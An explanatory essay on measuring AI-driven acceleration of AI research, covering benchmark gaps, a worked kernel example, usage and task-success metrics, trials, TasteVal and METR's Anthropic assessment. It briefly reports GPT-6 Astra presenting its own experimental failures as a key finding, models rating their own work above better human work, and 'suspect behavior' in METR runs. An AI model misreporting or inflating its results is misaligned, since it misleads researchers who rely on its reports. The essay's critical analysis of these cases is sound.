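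The score is the share of Epoch's requirements for an employee's work that the model's output met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues explain that the models could not necessarily take over 65% of the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones and a person would have had to reject or revise every piece of output. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, for example, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. An experienced researcher would probably have recognized the mistake, and producing such experiments faster would not speed up research. Epoch did remove one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

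The second round, in November, is the clearest evidence of a gap between a general score and useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are tied for the top score on the ECI. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but they tied on Epoch's tasks.

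None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, so a laboratory that let them grade their own research would get inflated scores.

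Epoch's test has only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true gap could be anywhere from a few points to about 30. The tasks and standards also come from a single organization. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, finance and AI research, even though the model is weak at software engineering. Fable 5.2's lead applies to the kind of work Epoch tested, and a laboratory with different work could find the opposite.

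## Following one change through every level

The gains described so far were each measured at one level. This section traces how a gain might pass from one level to the next, using the example of an AI system that writes a serving kernel twice as fast as the existing one. The steps by which an AI-made change enters a larger system and affects it are its **integration pathway**. Companies publish few of the numbers needed to trace this pathway, so the inputs below are assumptions about an imaginary AI company.

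### A worked example

| Step | What decides how much of the gain passes on | Assumed value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel accepted | Whether the test was right about its speed and correctness | Correct, twice as fast | The operation takes half the time |
| Kernel installed | The share of servers and requests it works on | All of them | The gain applies to the whole service |
| Service speeds up | The operation's share of serving time | 20% | 10% less chip time per request |
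| Compute freed | Serving's share of the company's compute (its total chip time) | 30% | 3% of all compute |
| Compute given to experiments | The share of freed compute they receive, and how much they had before | All of it; 40% of all compute | 7.5% more compute for experiments |
| Research speeds up | The elasticity of research to compute | 0.4 | 2.9% faster |
| Better model trained | How much a year of research normally achieves | Efficiency triples | Efficiency rises 3.10-fold instead |
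| Score measured | Points per unit of added efficiency | 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit | About 0.2 points after a year |

By Amdahl's law, the service becomes 1.11 times as productive (1/0.9). The compute available for experiments rises from 40% to 43% of the company's original compute, an increase of 7.5%.

An **elasticity** is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.4, doubling the compute for experiments would make research 1.32 times as fast (2^0.4). Here compute rises by only 7.5%, so research would be about 1.029 times as fast (1.075^0.4), and the company would make about 11 extra days of progress in a year.

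Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate the strength of a pathway by multiplying the elasticities of its steps. A similar shortcut works here because the changes are small:

research gain ≈ 0.5 × 0.20 × (0.30/0.40) × 0.4 = 3.0%

The 0.5 is the fraction of the operation's time that the new kernel saves. If the operation took 10% of serving time instead of 20%, or if the kernel worked on only half the servers, the research gain would halve. Effects shrink along this pathway because most of the factors are well below 1.

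On the day of installation, the model's benchmark score doesn't change, because the model is the same. The score will rise only if researchers use the extra compute to find a better training method and the company trains a new model with that method.

The size of that rise depends on how capability responds to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points for every 2.7-fold increase in its training compute, and they assume that better algorithms count the same as more compute. If efficiency would have tripled over the year anyway, research that is 2.9% faster makes it grow 3.10-fold instead, which adds about 0.2 points, too little for the index to detect.

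### Why the days don't add up forever

The company probably won't gain another 11 days every year, because improvements usually get harder to find as algorithms improve. Suppose that being 1% further ahead in efficiency makes the next proportional gain 1% slower to find. Once the company is 2.9% ahead of where it would have been, the harder search cancels out the benefit of the extra compute. Under this assumption, the equation from Cunningham and colleagues gives a lead of about 6 days after one year and never more than about 10.

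*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) likewise ties capability growth to compute growth. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete also grows half as fast. By that logic, a one-time increase in compute gives a one-time gain in capability, and capability keeps growing faster only if compute does too.

### Where the freed compute goes

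The company could also put the freed chips into training its next model. If that training run used the remaining 30% of the company's compute, adding all the freed chips would make it 10% larger. By the same 6.5-point rule, the new model would score about 0.6 points higher, three times the gain from a year of extra experiments.

Some of the saved capacity may not be available for research. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to their models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a developer may not control the chips that serve those customers and so may be unable to switch them to research. If half of the imaginary company's serving ran on such chips, experiments would gain 3.75% instead of 7.5%.

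The unit of measurement also matters. Epoch AI notes that research tends to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because chips sit idle between experiments and some jobs fail. The example needs no correction for this because it counts chip time throughout. If an analyst counted arithmetic operations instead, the chips that performed 3% of the company's operations could perform fewer after moving to research.

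Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Saving 3% of that would be worth $1.5 billion, a very large return on one kernel. But a company whose compute triples every year adds 3% in about ten days, so the saving would be hard to see in its overall growth.

### How much research depends on compute

The elasticity is probably the least certain number in the example. The value of 0.4 comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, who guess that a leading AI company with a tenth of its compute would make progress 40% as fast. (The elasticity follows from 0.1^0.4 ≈ 0.4.)

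Kokotajlo and Lifland started from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. That implies an elasticity of about 0.22. They lowered the 60% to 40% because they thought research at leading companies depended more on compute. The six researchers expected to be only 1.18 times as fast with ten times as much compute, which implies an elasticity of 0.07. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer to the second question was between 1.2 and 2 times, which implies an elasticity of 0.08 to 0.30.

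At the high end, Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who thought the Gemini program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". That gives an elasticity of 0.7, although the researcher may have meant compute for training as well as experiments.

The table shows how the result of the example changes with the elasticity and with the share of the freed compute that experiments receive.

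| Basis for the elasticity | Elasticity | Extra days in the first year if experiments get all of the saving | If they get half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll of six, ten times the compute | 0.07 | 2 | 1 |
| Poll of six, a tenth of the compute | 0.22 | 6 | 3 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess | 0.4 | 11 | 5 |
| Gemini researcher's guess | 0.7 | 19 | 10 |

These figures leave out the diminishing returns described above. Even so, they range from 1 to 19 days, although the kernel is equally fast in every case.

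Spending gives a less subjective estimate of the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, the elasticity of its research effort to each input equals that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for most of the rest, its elasticity would be around 0.6. But companies may misjudge which inputs help most, so budget shares mainly reflect their beliefs. The figure also combines compute for experiments and for the final training run.

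There may be no single right number, because the value of extra compute depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity is high when a company can easily replace one input with another and zero when it can't.

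When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, they got 2.58, which means that researchers and compute replace each other easily. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The data don't show which estimate is right, because there were only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute.

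A fixed exponent such as 0.4 assumes a substitution value of exactly 1, which lies between the two results. This is a reasonable approximation for a 7.5% change in compute but a poor one for a tenfold change. The poll of six is consistent with this, since respondents expected to lose much more from a cut in compute than they would gain from an increase.

The elasticity could also rise over time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a model in which better coding automation helps less as a project runs short of compute for experiments. Each extra hour of chip time would then be worth more, so a kernel that saved 3% of compute would speed up research more than it would now.

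### When effects grow

The same kernel may affect research by more than one route. Suppose the company's experiments also spend 20% of their time on the operation. The kernel then makes the experiments 1.11 times as productive, in addition to the 7.5% more chip time they receive from serving. Capacity for experiments rises by 19% in total, and research goes 7.4% faster. An analyst who followed only the serving route would estimate 2.9% and miss more than half of the effect.

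Small gains also multiply. If 24 separate changes each made research 2.9% faster, together they would double its pace. But they couldn't all come from serving, which takes only 30% of the company's compute. Even if serving needed no compute, experiments' share would rise from 40% to 70%, and research would be just 25% faster (1.75^0.4). Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel already running at 50% of the hardware's potential can at most double in speed. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while AI improves one part of the process and then slows when another part holds it back.

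A change can have a much larger effect if it makes something possible for the first time. For example, a kernel that saves no time but uses half the memory might let a company train on much longer documents with the chips it already has. Its speedup would be 1, so the calculation above would give a research gain of zero, yet the next model could be clearly better at long tasks. KernelEvolve did something similar when it supplied missing operations for Meta's chip.

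*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a related distinction for research as a whole. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more of the research that AI can already do, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, tasks complement one another, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another. If research is held up by decisions that only people can currently make, running twice as many AI agents may help very little, but an AI model that could make some of those decisions might help a great deal. A faster kernel is an efficiency gain unless the compute it saves helps to produce such an AI model.

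Savings can also raise revenue, because a cheaper service can attract more customers, and their payments can buy more chips for research. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and note that it can operate within a single company, without a noticeable effect on the wider economy. The loop is slower than moving chips from one team to another, because the company first has to earn the money and get the chips.

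### When effects reverse

More customers can also slow research. Suppose the company uses its saving to cut prices, and usage rises by 20%. Each request needs 10% less chip time, but serving now needs 32.4% of the original compute instead of 30% (30 × 0.9 × 1.2). If the company takes the difference from experiments, their share falls from 40% to 37.6%, and research slows by 2.4%. The company would lose about nine days of progress in a year even though the kernel worked perfectly, at least until the extra revenue paid for more chips.

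The size of these effects depends on how much of its compute a company uses for serving. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), an investor's report, puts running models at about two thirds of all AI compute. That figure includes companies that do no AI research, so the share at a leading developer may be quite different. If the imaginary company used 60% of its compute for serving and 25% for experiments, the same kernel could raise the compute for experiments by 24% and the pace of research by about 9%. A 20% rise in usage would also take away more compute.

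A kernel can directly make a model's answers worse, as some did in *FastKernels*. Smaller errors could do more damage in research because they are harder to notice. If a faulty kernel makes a good training method look bad, researchers may abandon the method, and running more experiments with the same kernel won't correct the mistake.

Whether a change counts as a gain can also depend on the measure. *FastKernels* scores a change by the geometric mean of its improvements in throughput and delay, so a change that improves one and worsens the other by the same factor gets no credit. A company that processes documents overnight might still accept longer delays in exchange for higher throughput, while one that runs a voice assistant would not.

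### What a result at one level says about another

Neither a gain nor a null result at one level establishes whether there is a gain at another. In the worked example, the kernel is twice as fast and the company saves 3% of its compute, yet the benchmark score is the same on installation day and only about 0.2 points higher a year later. A flat score is expected whether or not the kernel works, so it would count against the kernel's value only if the pathway predicted a rise large enough for the benchmark to detect.

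A twofold kernel speedup could make research 7.4% faster, 2.9% faster or 2.4% slower, depending on where else the company uses the kernel and what it does with the saving. Someone who claims a gain in research therefore has to measure research, or at least each step that leads to it.

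## Measuring research work: usage, task success, surveys and trials

Research has no natural unit, so companies and outside evaluators measure proxies: how much researchers use AI agents, how often the agents finish a task, how much people think AI helps them, and how well a model does in a controlled test. Usage is the easiest of these to count, but it is the weakest evidence of how fast research is progressing.

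### Agent hours, spending and lines of code

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not it produces anything useful, so an agent that spends the night on a dead end adds at least one to the total. Fortune (2026) nevertheless described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully describes it as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

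Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that usage had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day by October, 11 times the level in May. That amounts to two agents per researcher running around the clock. The October figure is per calendar day, whereas August's is per day worked, so for staff who work five days a week, 5.7 is equivalent to about 8 on August's basis.

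Spending has grown as fast. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, and the 90th percentile rose from about $7,000 to $23,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own costs. The chips could have served customers or run experiments instead, so the spending is some evidence that OpenAI finds the agents useful. But spending would also rise if researchers switched to a more expensive model or let agents run longer for the same result.

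Merged code is at least a product of the work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Its essay also gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, even though output was already rising in 2025.

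A simple calculation suggests that line counts can include more than the code engineers type and the code credited to Claude. If Claude's share of the typical engineer's code matches the company-wide figure of more than 80%, the rest is still up to 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024 (8 × 0.2), even though Anthropic says engineers now mostly direct and review code instead of typing it. Anthropic explains that the rest includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's code that it fails to attribute.

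More code speeds up research only if code was in short supply and the extra code is needed and works as well as the old code. Anthropic has found that human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. Some of the extra work also doesn't replace human work, so estimates of how long a person would have taken don't measure time saved. The engineer who oversaw Claude's 800 API fixes estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have happened.

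One of OpenAI's less prominent indicators, how often researchers need technical help from other teams, may be more telling. Posts have declined in one of the main internal channels for requesting such help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. Agents can't inflate this measure by running longer. It shows that they have taken over some work people used to do, but not what those people now do with the time.

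### How often agents finish a task

In November OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration*, with figures on how often agents succeed without human help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Task success and task length are both estimates. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify past sessions, estimated how long a person would have needed, and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 sessions succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, excluding the unclear ones gives a success rate of 57% (40/70), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so differences between the two reports could come from the change in method.

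The definition of success also differs between companies. At Anthropic, a Claude model judges whether Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. By that measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rate can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because the two companies use different judges and sort tasks differently (Anthropic by openness, OpenAI by length). A Claude judge may also miss the same mistakes that the agent misses.

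Success varies greatly with the kind of work. These rates come from the November report, two of them by way of iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
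| Writing code for serving models | 25% |

The last figure is consistent with FastKernels, where kernels that had passed their own tests also often failed inside a whole model. It is surprising at first because agents win contests for serving kernels.

This spread makes the overall rate sensitive to which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose they delegate only monitoring and serving code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents have not improved at either task. OpenAI itself warned, Infobae reports, that such changes may explain part of the improvement. In September OpenAI also found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would hold the success rate down even as the agents improved. To separate changes in the agents from changes in the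 tasks, a company could give every new model the same set of real tasks, or give agents a random sample of incoming work.

Even if the rise is entirely real, its value depends on how long it takes to explain a task and check the result. Call that time *c*, the time to do the task by hand *h*, and the success rate *p*. If a failure means starting over by hand, a researcher who delegates first should expect to spend

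c + (1 − p) × h

For a three-hour task with *c* = 30 minutes, the expected time is 169 minutes at March's 23% success rate and 127 minutes at October's 46%. The success rate doubled, but the expected saving grew almost fivefold, from 11 minutes to 53. With *c* = 60 minutes, delegating would have added an expected 19 minutes in March and saved 23 in October. Gains in task success can therefore matter more than they seem to, especially near the point where delegation starts to save time.

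The formula assumes that the researcher notices every failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. But the formula also gives no credit for partial success. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but those tasks may still have saved a lot of time.

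Saving time on tasks speeds up research only if those tasks were holding it up. The September report sorted agents' work by Epoch AI's list of research activities, and high-level planning took up a minimal share of the tokens. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the main bottlenecks.

### In-house results and benchmark time horizons

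A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks seems low compared with results on METR's benchmark, where the best models handle tasks that take people many hours. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the benchmark and the forecasts based on it badly overstate what AI can do inside an AI company.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates an agent's time horizon by fitting a curve that predicts its chance of success from task length, then finding the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. Naam used a similar method on in-house data and got an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly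 six and nine hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

Hanania repeats the argument in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, using Naam's chart to answer a critic who had extrapolated METR's and Epoch AI's trends to very short timelines.

Part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could then take an outsider more than two hours. Naam accepts this but replies that the gap is much larger than tenfold. If experts are ten times as fast, however, only a factor of three or four remains. If horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimates, the remaining factor equals a lag of seven or eight months, compared with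 about 20 months for the full gap.

The benchmark figures in the comparison are also uncertain. Naam's six and nine hours are predictions from a rule of thumb, and METR considers direct measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts with suspect behavior as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't regard any of the three results as robust.

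Naam's finding of slow growth depends heavily on the 80% threshold. OpenAI's published rates for the two length groups are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation, if one takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths and fits a logistic curve (the S-shaped curve METR uses) through the two points for each month:

| Success threshold | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
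| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon barely changes, because success on long tasks rose much more than the curve implies it did on short ones. The 80% figures lie far outside the range of the two points, so they are weak evidence on their own, though the October figure happens to match Naam's.

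The relevant threshold depends on how a company uses its agents. A researcher who checks every result can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time, while an agent that works unattended through a chain of ten steps needs a success rate far above 80% on each. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a benchmark horizon of 30 hours can do a week of unsupervised research, but it is weaker evidence that AI's usefulness in research is growing slowly.

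### What researchers believe and what trials find

Researchers can report how AI affects their own work. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organization what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model.

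The trade-offs imply rough speedups. With the elasticity of 0.4 from the worked example, a team that lost 30% of its compute would work at 87% of its former speed (0.7^0.4), so agents that exactly made up for the loss would make the team about 1.15 times as fast. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, the other answer gives a speedup of 1.67 times. Both speedups are well below the fourfold output that Anthropic's researchers reported for themselves, but those researchers were answering a different question, and people find hypothetical trades hard to judge. A team can also get through three months with fewer chips by putting off its largest experiments.

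METR's 2025 trial is the best-known warning against relying on such answers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

The slowdown was measured with AI models from early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study whose data suggest that newer models speed developers up materially. However, METR no longer trusts the design, because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to help with, not wanting to risk having to work without it.

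An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. Using AI throughout would cut the total from 10 hours to 7.5, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that benefit, the trial covers six tasks, and AI cuts their total from 6 hours to 5.5, a measured saving of about 8%.

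The other problem is that developers now run several agents at once. Suppose three tasks each take an hour by hand and 90 minutes with an agent, and a developer runs all three agents at the same time. Timing each task separately would suggest that AI makes the work take 50% longer, even though the developer finishes three hours' work in 90 minutes.

METR is exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. A trial could also randomize whole weeks or teams instead of single tasks and compare everything they finish, which would account for parallel work. This would be expensive, and few AI companies would want to take agents away from half their researchers. Even a perfect trial would measure only its participants' output. The extra output would speed up progress only if it was useful for building better models and wasn't held up waiting for chips or review.

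The 2025 result shows that beliefs can differ from measurements, but it doesn't justify marking down every later self-report by a fixed amount, because the size and direction of the error may well have changed along with the tools.

### Controlled tests of research skill

A controlled test gives people and models the same problem and compares their results, so researchers' choices about what to delegate don't affect the comparison. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher took a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

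The test favors the models because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. In another set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than either win rate.

Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

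*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) more systematically tested the skill of choosing experiments, which researchers often call "taste". It consists of eight research tasks in areas such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and defending them against hostile prompts. The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. The goal is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts new text.

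The person or model under test describes an experiment, and a fixed coding agent (Claude Opus 4.8) runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The person or model then decides what to try next. They never write code, which separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the baseline. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to reach the score the expert reached after 40, its "compute multiplier" is 2. If the model never reaches that score, the comparison uses the model's final score. For example, a model that takes all 40 hours to reach a score the expert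 reached after 10 has a multiplier of 0.25.

Averaged over eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half the chip time of the best of about three specialists per task. This is a tougher standard than the average specialist. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are so few tasks and their multipliers vary greatly. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person.

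The 2.3 multiplier measures efficiency, not the quality of the final result. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear sign of acceleration. One likely reason is that progress slows during an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on small refinements, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score many hours sooner.

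People kept some advantages. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to build on a lucky result. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The tasks may not require invention, or may not allow time for it.

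Real research also lacks the clear scoring that TasteVal provides. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the scores, so it isn't known how much worse they would have done without them.

The multiplier acts like extra compute for experiments, so the elasticity of 0.4 can be used to estimate roughly how much it would speed up research. If Opus 5.5 chose experiments in place of people as skilled as TasteVal's best experts, research would go about 1.4 times as fast (2.3^0.4), or between 1.06 and 1.8 times over the confidence interval. This assumes that the advantage carries over from one chip to thousands working in parallel, and from problems with a clear score to problems that researchers must first find and define. It also assumes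 that the company's researchers work without AI advice today, which is not true at OpenAI or Anthropic.

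## Has progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

Estimates like the one from TasteVal use what AI can do to predict how much it should speed up research. An analyst can also check whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to. To show that AI has accelerated AI progress, the analyst has to establish both that improvement has sped up and that AI caused the speedup. Benchmark scores can show the speedup, but to explain it, the analyst has to know what else changed at the company over the same period.

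### How a trend-break estimate works

The analyst plots each leading model's score on a capability index against its date, picks a date when the trend may have changed, and fits a line that can bend there:

score = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is time, t₀ is the break date, b is the slope before it and d is the change in slope after it. The acceleration is (b + d)/b, which equals 1 if the trend did not change.

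The result depends on several choices. Suppose a company's best model scores 100, 114 and 128 in January of three successive years, then 140 that July and 155 the following January. The company hasn't released the model that scored 155. For each period, the table uses a straight line between the first and last scores.

| Analyst's choice | Points per year before | Points per year after | Acceleration |
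|---|---|---|---|
| Break in the third January, all models | 14 | 27 | 1.93 |
| Same break, released models only | 14 | 24 | 1.71 |
| Break a year earlier, all models | 14 | 20.5 | 1.46 |
| Break six months later, all models | 16 | 30 | 1.88 |

An analyst who tries many break dates and reports the one that shows the largest speedup will exaggerate the acceleration, just as an agent that keeps the best of many noisy scores will exaggerate its performance.

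A single jump can also look like a steeper trend. If models usually improve by 14 points a year but one unusually large model adds an extra 8 points at once, growth that year is 22 points, or 1.57 times the usual rate. After another ordinary year, average growth over the two years is 18 points, or 1.29 times the usual rate. Models released after a jump are therefore the best evidence of whether the pace has changed.

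A claim that progress is "twice as fast" also means little unless it includes the scale. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five index points double a model's time horizon, a gain of 14 points a year means that the horizon grows 7-fold a year. At 1.9 times that rate, it grows 40-fold. Even on the slower trend, the horizon measured in hours rises by more each year than the year before.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

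The most thorough study of both questions is METR's assessment of Anthropic, conducted from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR staff saw scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic turned down a few of their data requests.

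On Anthropic's own index, the 1.9-fold growth rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) amounts to about two years of progress at the company's earlier pace in the year since October 2025.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively puts AI's share at about 80%.

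METR also saw no major limit on algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Readers can check only part of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public version includes the index estimate but omits the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's judgment about AI's share also relies on internal evidence that outsiders can't see. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

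Publishing everything might not settle the question, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

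### How solid is the doubling?

Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. The bottom of that range is well below the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This can happen because a confidence interval covers only the noise within one method of analysis, not the uncertainty about which method to use.

The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October 2026. The newer models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Zvi points out that one could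 argue this from the released models alone.

When METR included models from other companies, the acceleration fell from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which METR lists among the ways it could be overestimating the acceleration. If a more typical earlier rate was 36% higher than Anthropic's, the same recent growth would be an acceleration of only 1.4, and part of Anthropic's speedup would have been catching up with other companies.

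Like most benchmarks, the index also favors tasks that are easy to grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*).

Other evidence suggests that the index may miss some of the acceleration. Model 2, one of the unreleased models, is only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, or about a month's progress. Yet Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 made a big jump on a test of how well it can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Zvi guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 many general skills because it was only for internal use.

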